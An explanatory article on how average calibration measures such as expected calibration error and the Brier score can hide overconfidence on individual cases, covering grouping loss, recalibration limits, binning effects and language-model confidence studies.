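# How good average calibration can hide overconfidence in individual high-stakes cases

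## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A confidence score is the probability that a forecaster or a model assigns to an event or to its own answer. Weather services publish these scores (an 80% chance of rain tomorrow), and a language model, a program trained to produce text, can attach one to an answer about a drug dose or a point of law. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of all events given an 80% score occur. Engineers use confidence scores to decide which answers a system may act on alone and which a person should check first, so it matters what calibration establishes about them.

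### Scores, true probabilities and frequencies

Take a forecaster who, over several years, puts the chance of rain at 80% on a hundred different days. Call the score S, so that S is 0.8 on each of these days. Each day also has a true probability, Q, which is the chance of rain given everything in the data the forecaster had. Nobody knows Q for a single day, and the hundred days need not share one value. The observed frequency, C, is the average of Q over all the days with the same score. If Q was 0.95 on half of the days and 0.65 on the other half, C is 0.8. Anyone can estimate C by counting, because over many days the share of wet ones comes close to it. (The letters S and Q follow *Beyond calibration* (2022), a paper on grouping loss, the error that arises when cases with different Q receive the same score.)

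The forecaster is calibrated if C equals S at every score. Rain on about 80 of the hundred days is consistent with calibration. Rain on only 60 would make the forecaster overconfident at this score, and rain on 90 would make them underconfident. A claim of overconfidence or underconfidence needs to specify which cases it covers, since the same forecaster can be overconfident about summer storms and calibrated for the rest of the year.

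Q, the chance of an outcome given the input, is hard to define. A. P. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* discusses one attempt, which defines the chance of rain as the long-run share of rainy days among all days that were identical in every relevant respect when the forecaster spoke. Dawid doubted that anyone could pick out such days, or that two forecasters would pick the same ones. Calibration avoids this difficulty by comparing scores with counts of outcomes. Q has a clearer meaning for a computer model, because the input is a definite object, such as a text or a scan. But exactly the same input seldom turns up twice, so Q usually can't be determined.

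### Measuring the gap

Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and few cases share exactly the same one, so accuracy is hard to measure at each score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the range into intervals of equal width, called bins, and compute the mean confidence and accuracy (the share that were right) of the predictions in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence.

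Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the analyst uses three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. The gaps enter without their signs. That makes a difference here, because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Its mean confidence over all 100 answers is 0.675 and its accuracy 0.62, so a comparison of the two totals would show a gap of only 0.055. (Errors in opposite directions can still cancel inside a bin, a defect that a later section takes up.)

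A model that chooses among several classes gives each one a probability, but calibration is usually checked only for the largest. Guo and colleagues define calibration this way, as the match between the model's confidence in its predicted class and how often that class is correct. For example, a program that reads skin photographs might assign 0.85 to a harmless mole, 0.10 to a rash and 0.05 to melanoma. The standard test measures whether predictions made with 0.85 confidence are right 85% of the time. It doesn't check the 0.05 for melanoma, which may be the number a doctor cares about most.

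The Brier score needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, graded weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0.8 costs 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, and the Brier score is the mean of these penalties. Brier's worry was that forecasters shade their forecasts to suit whatever system grades them. The squared penalty takes away the reason to do so. If the true probability is Q and the forecaster reports S, the expected penalty is

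Q(1 − S)² + (1 − Q)S² = (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only if S equals Q. If Q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 1.0 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the true distribution is the forecast with the smallest expected loss, as Foster and Hart (2026) put it in *Proper Calibeating*. ECE is not proper. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that giving every answer the model's overall accuracy as its confidence score is enough to push ECE toward zero.

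### Calibration and discrimination

Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had announced 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on them, but those forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The actual forecaster did better by distinguishing wet occasions from dry ones, with a Brier score of 0.095 against 0.21 for the constant 30%. (Brier's own figures are twice these because his formula also counts the "no rain" column.)

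Discrimination is a model's ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scores without any information give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose scores are all far too high can still have a high AUROC.

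In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its ratings still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved about 5% of the problems it rated between 0.50 and 0.59, and three of the eight it rated in the 0.80s. The evidence for this ranking ability is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence, because there were only nine successes and several used the same proof idea. Still, a mathematician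 with limited time would do better to start with the problems the model rated highest than to pick at random.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) shows the opposite case. Jais, a small language model extended for Arabic, answered 31% of 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions correctly with a mean confidence of 62%. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which makes extreme confidences less extreme by dividing the model's internal scores by one number fitted on separate questions. The ECE fell from about 0.31 to 0.042, but nearly all the confidences were now close to 0.3, barely above the accuracy expected from guessing. The AUROC, computed from the top option's lead over the runner-up, was 0.579. By ECE alone, these scores are far better than the conjecture solver's, even though they are close to the constant 30% forecast.

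Temperature scaling is a form of recalibration, which adjusts each score after training using only the score itself, so two cases with the same original score also get the same adjusted score. Dawid gives a weather example in which it rains on 20% of the days for which a forecaster announces 30%, so the forecaster's next 30% is read as 20%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistics can correct a mismatch between scores and frequencies but cannot make a forecast better at separating one kind of day from another.

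### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster states a probability, but with a language model, researchers first have to decide which number to treat as its confidence. There are three common choices.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities from which it generates text. A language model produces its output in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, one can compare the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to one, as Mariya did. This still requires deciding which letters to count. Jais often placed its probability on Arabic letters instead of Latin ones, and counting only the Latin letters changed the chosen option on 35% of the Arabic questions. For longer answers, one multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so the result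 depends on length and wording as well as content.

Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage, either after it answers or before it attempts the task, as Khaitan and colleagues did. Asking beforehand is useful for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models working at a computer's command line, showed each model only the task instruction, averaged five estimates of its chance of success, and defined overconfidence as the mean estimate minus the actual success rate. Stated percentages tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model gave an average confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Across models from six companies, 120 of the 167 wrong answers in the part of the test with buried evidence had a stated confidence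 above 80.

The last method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) drew 16 answers from a Qwen model to each of 1,500 short factual questions, used a model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share that agreed as the confidence. Their measure of calibration error, which is related to ECE but squares the gaps, was 0.251 for agreement and 0.778 for the percentages the model stated. The AUROC was 0.825 for agreement and 0.559 for the stated percentages. A calibration figure therefore depends on both the model and the method used to extract its confidence, and is hard to interpret if a report omits the method.

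When confidence is measured by agreement among a model's answers, a model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times out of 16 gets the highest possible confidence score. Training may not fix this. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how consistent the model's answers were, whether or not the most common answer was right.

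### From weather offices to language models

Most of these tools come from meteorology. Brier cited articles from as early as 1906 on the merits of attaching numbers to forecasts, and in 1965 the US National Weather Service began to publish rain probabilities nationwide. Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) split the Brier score into the uncertainty of the weather, the reliability of the forecasts (what this field calls calibration) and their resolution, which is close to discrimination. Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reported that American forecasters gave reliable probabilities, which suggested that people could learn the skill. In 1982, Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect to be well calibrated, however bad the record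 so far. He considered this a problem for the theory of rational belief.

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to calibration in machine learning. They compared two networks that sort small images into 100 categories, a 5-layer design from the 1990s and a contemporary 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but clearly overconfident. Part of their explanation is that training continues to reward higher confidence after the network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. They also found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, removed most of the calibration error on most datasets.

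Language models have the same problem, and their developers have mostly stopped reporting on it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that training on human feedback had made the model's calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Independent researchers have filled some of the gap, and their results give a reason to be careful with averages. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed agents through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

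A doctor with one scan and a score of 0.95 wants to know how likely the model is to be right about that patient, especially if a mistake would cause serious harm. A published expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 means that scores are close, on average, to the model's accuracy across patients with similar scores. The model could still be overconfident about this patient, and the ECE doesn't show whether it is.

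## How can a calibrated model be far wrong about individual cases?

A calibrated model can be overconfident about a single patient because calibration constrains only the average error across all patients with the same score, where overestimates and underestimates cancel.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.9. In 800 ordinary cases, the answer is right with probability 0.99. The other 200 cases are unusual (they might be scans from an old machine), and the probability is 0.54. About 792 + 108 = 900 answers will be right, so the observed frequency matches the confidence score and the model is perfectly calibrated. But it is underconfident by 0.09 on each ordinary case and overconfident by 0.36 on each unusual one. About 92 of its 100 errors will be in the unusual cases.

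Calibration limits how many cases a model can be badly wrong about. At a score of 0.9, at most a tenth of the cases can be ones the model always gets wrong, since otherwise its accuracy at that score would be below 0.9. At a score of 0.99, the limit is one in a hundred. But the score doesn't show which cases these are, and for them it can be off by nearly its full value.

### Three sources of loss

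The Brier score registers these hidden errors along with everything else. Some algebra separates them. Write Y for the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and split the error of a score into three steps:

S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y).

Now square both sides and average over all cases. This produces three squares and three cross terms, and each cross term averages to zero. Two of them contain Q − Y. Among cases with the same input, S, C and Q are fixed and Y averages to Q, so Q − Y averages to zero. The other cross term is 2(S − C)(C − Q). Among cases with the same score, S and C are fixed and Q averages to C, because that is how C is defined, so this term vanishes too. With E standing for the average over all cases, the result is

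E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The last term has this form because Q(1 − Q) is the variance of an outcome that happens with probability Q.

E[(S − C)²] is the calibration loss, which is zero if every score matches its observed frequency. E[(C − Q)²] is the grouping loss. It measures how widely the true probabilities vary among cases with the same score. E[Q(1 − Q)] is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if every score equalled the true probability. (The formula in the previous section, (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q), has calibration loss and grouping loss still combined in its first term.)

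For the 1,000 answers the calculation goes as follows:

| Cases | Number | Q | (S − C)² | (C − Q)² | Q(1 − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0099 |
| Unusual | 200 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.1296 | 0.2484 |
| Average over all | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.0576 |

The expected Brier score is 0 + 0.0324 + 0.0576 = 0.09. Although the expected calibration error is zero, the score in this population typically differs from the true probability by 0.18, the square root of the grouping loss (0.0324).

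Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, derived this three-part split for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which only the true distribution gets the best expected score. They had introduced the term "grouping loss" a year earlier. Their example of how grouping loss can arise has eight cases, each described by two features. The model's score depends only on one feature, while the true probability depends only on the other. Four cases get a score of 0.9, though two of them are certain to be positive and two have a 50% chance. The other four get 0.3, and all have a 50% chance. In the single-outcome form of the Brier score, calibration loss and grouping loss are each about 0.031 and the irreducible loss is 0.1875. Kull and Flach compare this model with one that gives the last four cases 0.4 instead of 0.3. The second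 model's calibration loss is about half as large, but its grouping loss is the same, because both models give equal scores to the same sets of cases.

### The older split into two

Statisticians split the Brier score into calibration loss and refinement loss long before the term "grouping loss" existed. Foster and Hart credit this decomposition to Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). Refinement loss is E[C(1 − C)], the expected Brier score that remains after each score S is replaced by its observed frequency C. In the example, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the sum of the grouping loss and the irreducible loss.

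Foster and Hart describe the refinement loss as the lowest Brier score you can reach by relabelling a model's scores, provided that cases with the same original score get the same new label. You reach this minimum by labelling each group with how often the outcome occurred in it. Those labels are also the best ones under every other proper scoring rule, so the best choice of labels doesn't depend on squaring the errors.

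Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* expresses refinement as the uncertainty of the events minus the resolution of the forecasts. Uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the overall frequency. Resolution is the improvement from sorting cases into groups with different frequencies. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.09 and the resolution is 0 because there is only one group. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this kind of split from yes-or-no events to events with any finite number of outcomes.

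The older splits have a practical advantage because anyone with a list of scores and outcomes can estimate every term. But neither contains Q, so neither shows the 200 unusual cases separately. The extra errors in those cases are mixed in with errors that no model could have avoided.

### Perfect calibration from a constant

If the 1,000 answers are the whole test, the score of 0.9 is the model's overall accuracy repeated 1,000 times, and is as uninformative as the constant 30% rain forecast in the previous section. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a starker example. Half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, but the model gives all of them 0.5. The calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.09, so almost two thirds of the Brier score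 comes from treating the two kinds of input alike.

The same thing can happen with more than one score, where it is harder to notice. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts cases into malignant and benign. After training, an engineer overwrites its confidences with 0.7 for every malignant prediction and 0.8 for every benign one, to match how often each kind was right on a validation set. The accuracy doesn't change and the calibration looks good, but a doubtful malignant prediction now has the same score as an obvious one.

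Matta and colleagues point out that a score can be calibrated on a whole test and badly miscalibrated on part of it. Their example is the set of answers the model got wrong, where accuracy is zero by construction, so any score above zero is overconfident. This example is weaker than the point it supports, because nobody can pick out the wrong answers in advance, and even a model whose scores all equalled the true probabilities would look overconfident on them. The 200 unusual cases are a fairer test, because someone could recognise them from the input before the outcome is known.

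### Why the Brier score can't reveal the problem alone

Consider three populations of 1,000 cases, all with a score of 0.9:

| True probabilities | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 for 800, 0.54 for 200 | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.0576 | 0.09 |
| 1 for 900, 0 for 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.9 each, and about 900 are right. If every answer's true probability of being right was 0.9, no model could give better scores from the same input. But if the true probabilities were all 1 or 0, the model was 90% confident in about 100 answers that were certain to be wrong, a mistake a better model would not make. An analyst can't distinguish these cases using only scores and outcomes, which are all that the reliability diagram, the expected calibration error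 and the AUROC use.

*Beyond calibration* gives the example of a Brier score of 0.15. A model could get this score with ideal probabilities on a noisy problem, or with poor probabilities on a problem with almost no noise. A proper scoring rule is good for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether the best of them is good enough to use. To find that out, one has to look for features of the inputs that predict where the errors fall (a later section describes how).

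### What recalibration leaves in place

If a recalibration rule is invertible, different scores stay different, so the same cases share a score before and after the adjustment. The spread of true probabilities around the average for those cases is therefore unchanged. Grouping loss is the size of this spread, so such a rule can't change it.

For example, suppose the model had originally given all 1,000 answers a score of 0.97, and an engineer recalibrated this to 0.9. The calibration loss falls from 0.0049 to zero and the Brier score from 0.0949 to 0.09, but the grouping loss stays at 0.0324. Overconfidence on the unusual cases shrinks only from 0.43 to 0.36. Recalibration also makes the scores worse on the 800 ordinary cases, where 0.97 was within 0.02 of the true probability and 0.9 is 0.09 too low. The average still improves because squaring gives larger errors more weight.

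A rule that merges different scores can increase the grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* proves that the increase equals the average variance of C among cases given the same new score. If equal numbers of cases with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8 all get a new score of 0.7, the grouping loss for those cases rises by 0.01. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes, can merge neighbouring scores like this. If the merged scores already had equal frequencies, the grouping loss stays the same. It never goes down, which explains the limit on statistical correction that Zhu and Ebert noted.

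Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. *Beyond calibration* tested image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Recalibrating a network called ConvNeXt Tiny with isotonic regression reduced its estimated calibration loss from 0.017 to zero, but its estimated grouping loss (strictly, a lower bound) went from 0.036 to 0.039. The recalibrated network was still strongly overconfident on some of the images and underconfident on the rest. On ImageNet's standard validation photographs, however, the same estimation method detected little or no grouping loss, so a large hidden error isn't inevitable.

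Charpentier and Fernandes Machado ran a simulation in which they knew the true probabilities, so they could compute the grouping loss directly. Recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero for all three of their scores but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Using both available features in the model instead of one reduced the grouping loss, while rounding the scores to a few values increased it.

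Their results on real data are more mixed. On a standard dataset of German credit applicants, recalibration improved a logistic regression but made a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) worse under one proper scoring rule, the logarithmic loss, which rose from 0.52 to 0.63. Recalibration is guaranteed to help only if modelers know the observed frequencies exactly. In practice they estimate them from a limited sample, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the gain.

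Most recalibration rules change the scores without reversing the order of any two cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that under such a rule, any cutoff on the new scores picks out the same cases as some cutoff on the old ones. So if a hospital sends the least confident tenth of its cases to a doctor, recalibration won't change which patients the doctor sees, apart from ties.

### Adding the best possible accuracy doesn't help

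A model can be calibrated and as accurate as possible without its scores being near the true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* gives a simple example, for a question with two possible answers. The model gives "yes" a probability of either 0.2 or 0.7. Among the cases with a score of 0.7, the true probability of "yes" is 0.55 for half and 0.85 for the other half. Among those with a score of 0.2, it is 0.05 for half and 0.35 for the other half. The model is calibrated because the true probabilities average 0.7 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Its accuracy is also the best possible, because accuracy depends only on choosing the more likely answer, and every score is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability. But in every case, the score differs from the true probability by 0.15.

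The 800/200 example works the same way. If each question has two possible answers, the model's answer in an unusual case is right with probability 0.54 and the alternative with probability 0.46. So the model gives the best available answer to all 1,000 questions, and its 90% accuracy is the highest possible from the same inputs. It is still overconfident by 0.36 on the 200 unusual cases.

Because examples like these can seem contrived, *Beyond calibration* adds one that looks more like a neural network. A network's last layer typically computes a weighted sum of features and turns it into a score, so many different inputs with the same sum get the same score. In the example, the true probability varies among those inputs, rising in one direction and falling by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the deviations cancel at every score. The example shows that nothing in the usual design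 of a network, or in the usual tests, rules this out, though it doesn't show that real networks behave this way.

Even specialists often mistake calibrated scores for true probabilities. The appendix to *Beyond calibration* collects examples from well-regarded works. One is a 2016 encyclopedia entry by Flach, who had written about grouping loss with Kull a year earlier. The entry says that a well-calibrated classifier approximates the true class probabilities "in some sense". This is true on average, but the scores for individual cases can be far from the true probabilities.

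### Calibration is relative to information

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado generalise the three-part split by asking how much of the available information a forecast retains. A model reduces a whole input, perhaps an image with millions of pixels, to a single number. Calibration compares that number with how often the outcome occurs among all cases given the same number. One could also group cases using more of the information about them, which makes the groups smaller, and measure how often the outcome occurs in each group.

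Let A be some information about a case and B be richer information that includes A. Write Q_A for the frequency of the outcome among cases that are identical in A, and Q_B for the frequency among cases identical in B. For any forecast T that depends only on A, the Brier version of the result is

E[(T − Y)²] = E[(T − Q_A)²] + E[(Q_A − Q_B)²] + E[Q_B(1 − Q_B)].

The proof is the same as before, with Q_A and Q_B replacing C and Q. If A is the score and B is the input, the formula reduces to calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. One can also insert further levels of information, each of which adds a term for the loss from not using it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this a chain decomposition and prove it for all proper scoring rules.

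To extend the example, suppose a laboratory test that isn't part of the model's input would divide the 200 unusual cases into 100 with a probability of 0.9 and 100 with a probability of 0.18. The best forecasts at each level are then as follows:

| Information retained | Best forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score | 0.9 for all | 0.09 |
| Whether the case is unusual | 0.99 or 0.54 | 0.0576 |
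| That and the laboratory test | 0.99, 0.9 or 0.18 | 0.0317 |

Every row of this table is perfectly calibrated. A patient in the last group could truthfully hear a calibrated probability of 0.9, 0.54 or 0.18, depending on how much the forecaster uses. The table also shows that "irreducible" loss is irreducible only for a given input, since the laboratory test removes almost half of it. (Whether the chain ends in one true probability for each single case is a question for a later section.)

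The grouping loss is zero only if the score is sufficient, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known. This is a demanding condition for a single number to meet. DeGroot and Fienberg had already used sufficiency, an old idea in statistics, to compare forecasters. With the logarithmic loss in place of the Brier score, the grouping loss equals the amount of information about the outcome that is in the input but not in the score.

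Averaging two calibrated models can produce a forecast that is miscalibrated but better than either, because it retains more information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two models that each give scores of 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. If both give 0.25 the event never happens, if both give 0.75 it always happens, and if they disagree it happens half the time. Each model is perfectly calibrated, but their average is not, because the event never happens when the average is 0.25. The average still has a better Brier score, 0.156 against 0.1875 for each model alone, so someone choosing among the three by calibration error would reject the best forecast. Recalibration can remove the average's miscalibration and lower its Brier score to 0.125.

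### Training for refinement first

If recalibration can easily fix calibration loss after training but can't reduce grouping loss, it seems sensible to focus training on reducing refinement loss, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Engineers usually train a network over the same data many times and keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. Berta and colleagues found that calibration loss and refinement loss reach their minimums at different points in training, so the version with the lowest total loss minimizes neither.

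Their alternative is to recalibrate a copy of the model with temperature scaling after every pass through the data, and to record the loss that remains. By the same reasoning as Foster and Hart's minimum, this loss estimates the refinement loss. The estimate is rough because temperature scaling can't produce every possible relabelling. The engineer keeps the version with the lowest remaining loss and recalibrates it for use. In their experiments, the procedure gave a lower final loss across several kinds of model and data. They also proved, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that calibration and refinement call for different training settings. The method matters most for models trained on the same data repeatedly, including language models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to a task.

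If two models predict the same event from the same inputs, the one with lower refinement loss also has lower grouping loss. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so any difference in refinement loss must come from grouping loss. This lets us compare models even if nobody knows the true probabilities. The comparison doesn't work when the score is the probability that the model's own answer is right, because two models may answer the same question differently and so be predicting different events.

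Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also train in two stages with their method, RefCal. In the refinement stage, the network learns to represent images of the same class by similar lists of numbers and images of different classes by dissimilar ones. The researchers then freeze these representations and train a classifier on them with a standard calibration method. On an image dataset modified to make some classes much rarer than others, adding the refinement stage to one such method raised accuracy from 49% to 56% and lowered the expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.08. But adding it to another method, MixUp, which trains on blends of images, raised the calibration error on the same dataset from 0.06 to 0.19.

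Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also use "refinement" in a different sense. They measure it by AUROC, which rose slightly, from 0.944 to 0.950. AUROC reflects only the order of the scores, so it doesn't estimate refinement loss, and a higher value doesn't show that scores improved for any particular group of cases.

Both methods also reward average improvement, which is a problem when the unusual cases are rare. If 200 of 1,000 cases are unusual, separating them from the ordinary cases would lower the Brier score by 0.0324, more than a third of the total. If only 2 are unusual and the true probabilities are the same, a calibrated constant score would be about 0.989, which is overconfident by 0.45 on those two cases. Separating them would lower the Brier score by only 0.0004, and an engineer comparing two versions of a model could easily mistake a difference that small for noise.

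## What do binning and averaging hide?

The examples in the previous section gave the observed frequency at every score. With a real test set, an analyst has to estimate it from outcomes, usually by sorting the answers into bins by score and averaging the gaps between each bin's mean score and its observed frequency. This can miss large errors in the scores and can also show errors that don't exist.

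### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence score of 0.91 and the other half 0.99. The answers at 0.91 are right 99% of the time, and those at 0.99 are right 91% of the time. A bin from 0.9 to 1 then shows no gap between mean confidence and accuracy, since both are 0.95, although every score is off by 0.08. At 0.99, 9% of the answers are wrong, which is nine times the 1% that the score implies.

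This is an ordinary calibration failure, unlike the grouping loss in the 800/200 example. The two kinds of answer have different scores, so splitting the bin at 0.95 exposes the problem. But an analyst can't tell from the binned figure that the bin needs splitting, or where to split it.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned calibration error never exceeds the true error. The absolute value of an average of signed gaps can't be larger than the average of their absolute values, so merging scores into a bin can reduce the measured error but can't increase it. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. For example, suppose a model's scores all lie very close to 0.5, inside one bin, and the event always happens at half of those scores and never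 at the other half. Each score is wrong by about 0.5, but the errors cancel when averaged, so the binned error is close to zero.

Real models aren't that perverse, but the effect shows up in them too. Kumar and colleagues took a trained network for ImageNet photographs and recalibrated it on 20,000 images with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. They used another 5,000 images to place the bin edges and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, the calibration error came out at about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (These figures are root-mean-square gaps, but the ordinary ECE behaved the same way.)

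Their remedy changes the model instead of the measurement. After fitting a curve to the scores, they replace each score with the curve's average value in its bin. The model then outputs only one score per bin, so errors at different scores can't cancel within a bin. However, the scores are coarser, and merging them can raise the grouping loss, as the previous section explained.

### Rare cases barely move the average

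If 100 of 10,000 answers have a score of 0.99 but only 84% of those 100 are right, the gap for them is 0.15. They are a hundredth of the answers, so they add only 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015 to the ECE. A user who trusted the score would expect one error among the 100 but get 16.

Binning can reduce even the 0.0015 to zero. With 15 bins of equal width, the top bin starts at about 0.933. Suppose it also contains 900 answers with a score of 0.95, of which 870 are right instead of the expected 855. The expected number of right answers in the bin is then 855 + 99 = 954, which equals the actual number, 870 + 84 = 954, because the slight underconfidence on the 900 answers exactly cancels the severe overconfidence on the 100.

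One response is to square the gaps before averaging them, then take the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) uses this version because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. If the other 9,900 answers are calibrated and the 100 overconfident ones are in their own bin, the root-mean-square gap is 0.015. That is ten times the ECE, but still small given that those 100 answers contain 16 times as many errors as their confidence implies.

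The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends it for applications that need to avoid risk, because an average can hide a large error. It doesn't weight bins by size, but it is very sensitive to chance. In a bin with five answers at a score of 0.9, the accuracy can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.1. About 8% of the time, two or more of the five are wrong and the gap is 0.3 or larger. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training for calibration, leaves the measure out of its experiments because of this sensitivity. The maximum also uses the same bins as the average, so it misses errors that cancel within a bin and is zero in the example with 0.91 and 0.99.

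Counting high-confidence errors is a simpler check. *CropCop* (2026) describes a model that sorts photographs of plants into 120 classes of health and disease. The compressed version had an ECE of 1.58% on its test set, and 82 of its wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.95, including 18 above 0.99. These counts are useful to anyone planning to review the model's mistakes, but assessing calibration also requires the total number of predictions above each threshold. If fewer than 1,800 predictions scored above 0.99, 18 errors are more than the scores imply. If there were many more, 18 errors could be consistent with perfect calibration.

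Gaps reported for each bin are also more informative than their average. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had language models fill in missing parts of proofs and state their confidence on a five-level scale. For almost all the models, the largest gaps were at the two highest levels, so a rule that accepted only confident answers would have been unsafe. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of 0.008 at the top level. However, the test's 200 predictions per model are a small sample for a claim about very confident answers.

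### Small samples make good models look bad

Cancellation and weighting both make the ECE too low. With a small test set, chance pushes it the other way.

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers a score of 0.9, on average 18 will be right, but in any one test the number may be 16 or 20. The ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between the score and the fraction of right answers, so both results count as miscalibration and don't cancel out across tests. The expected absolute gap is about 0.05 for 20 answers, 0.024 for 100, and 0.005 for 2,000.

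Roelofs and colleagues measured the size of this bias. They fitted smooth curves to the scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers to create artificial models with a known calibration error, then repeatedly drew test sets from these models. In one simulation, they drew a million test sets of 200 cases each from a perfectly calibrated model, and the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins was still systematically large. The bias was worst for the best-calibrated models. It also affected the choice of recalibration method. When they used ECE to choose a method for each of the ten classifiers, the choice matched their best estimate of the correct one only three times.

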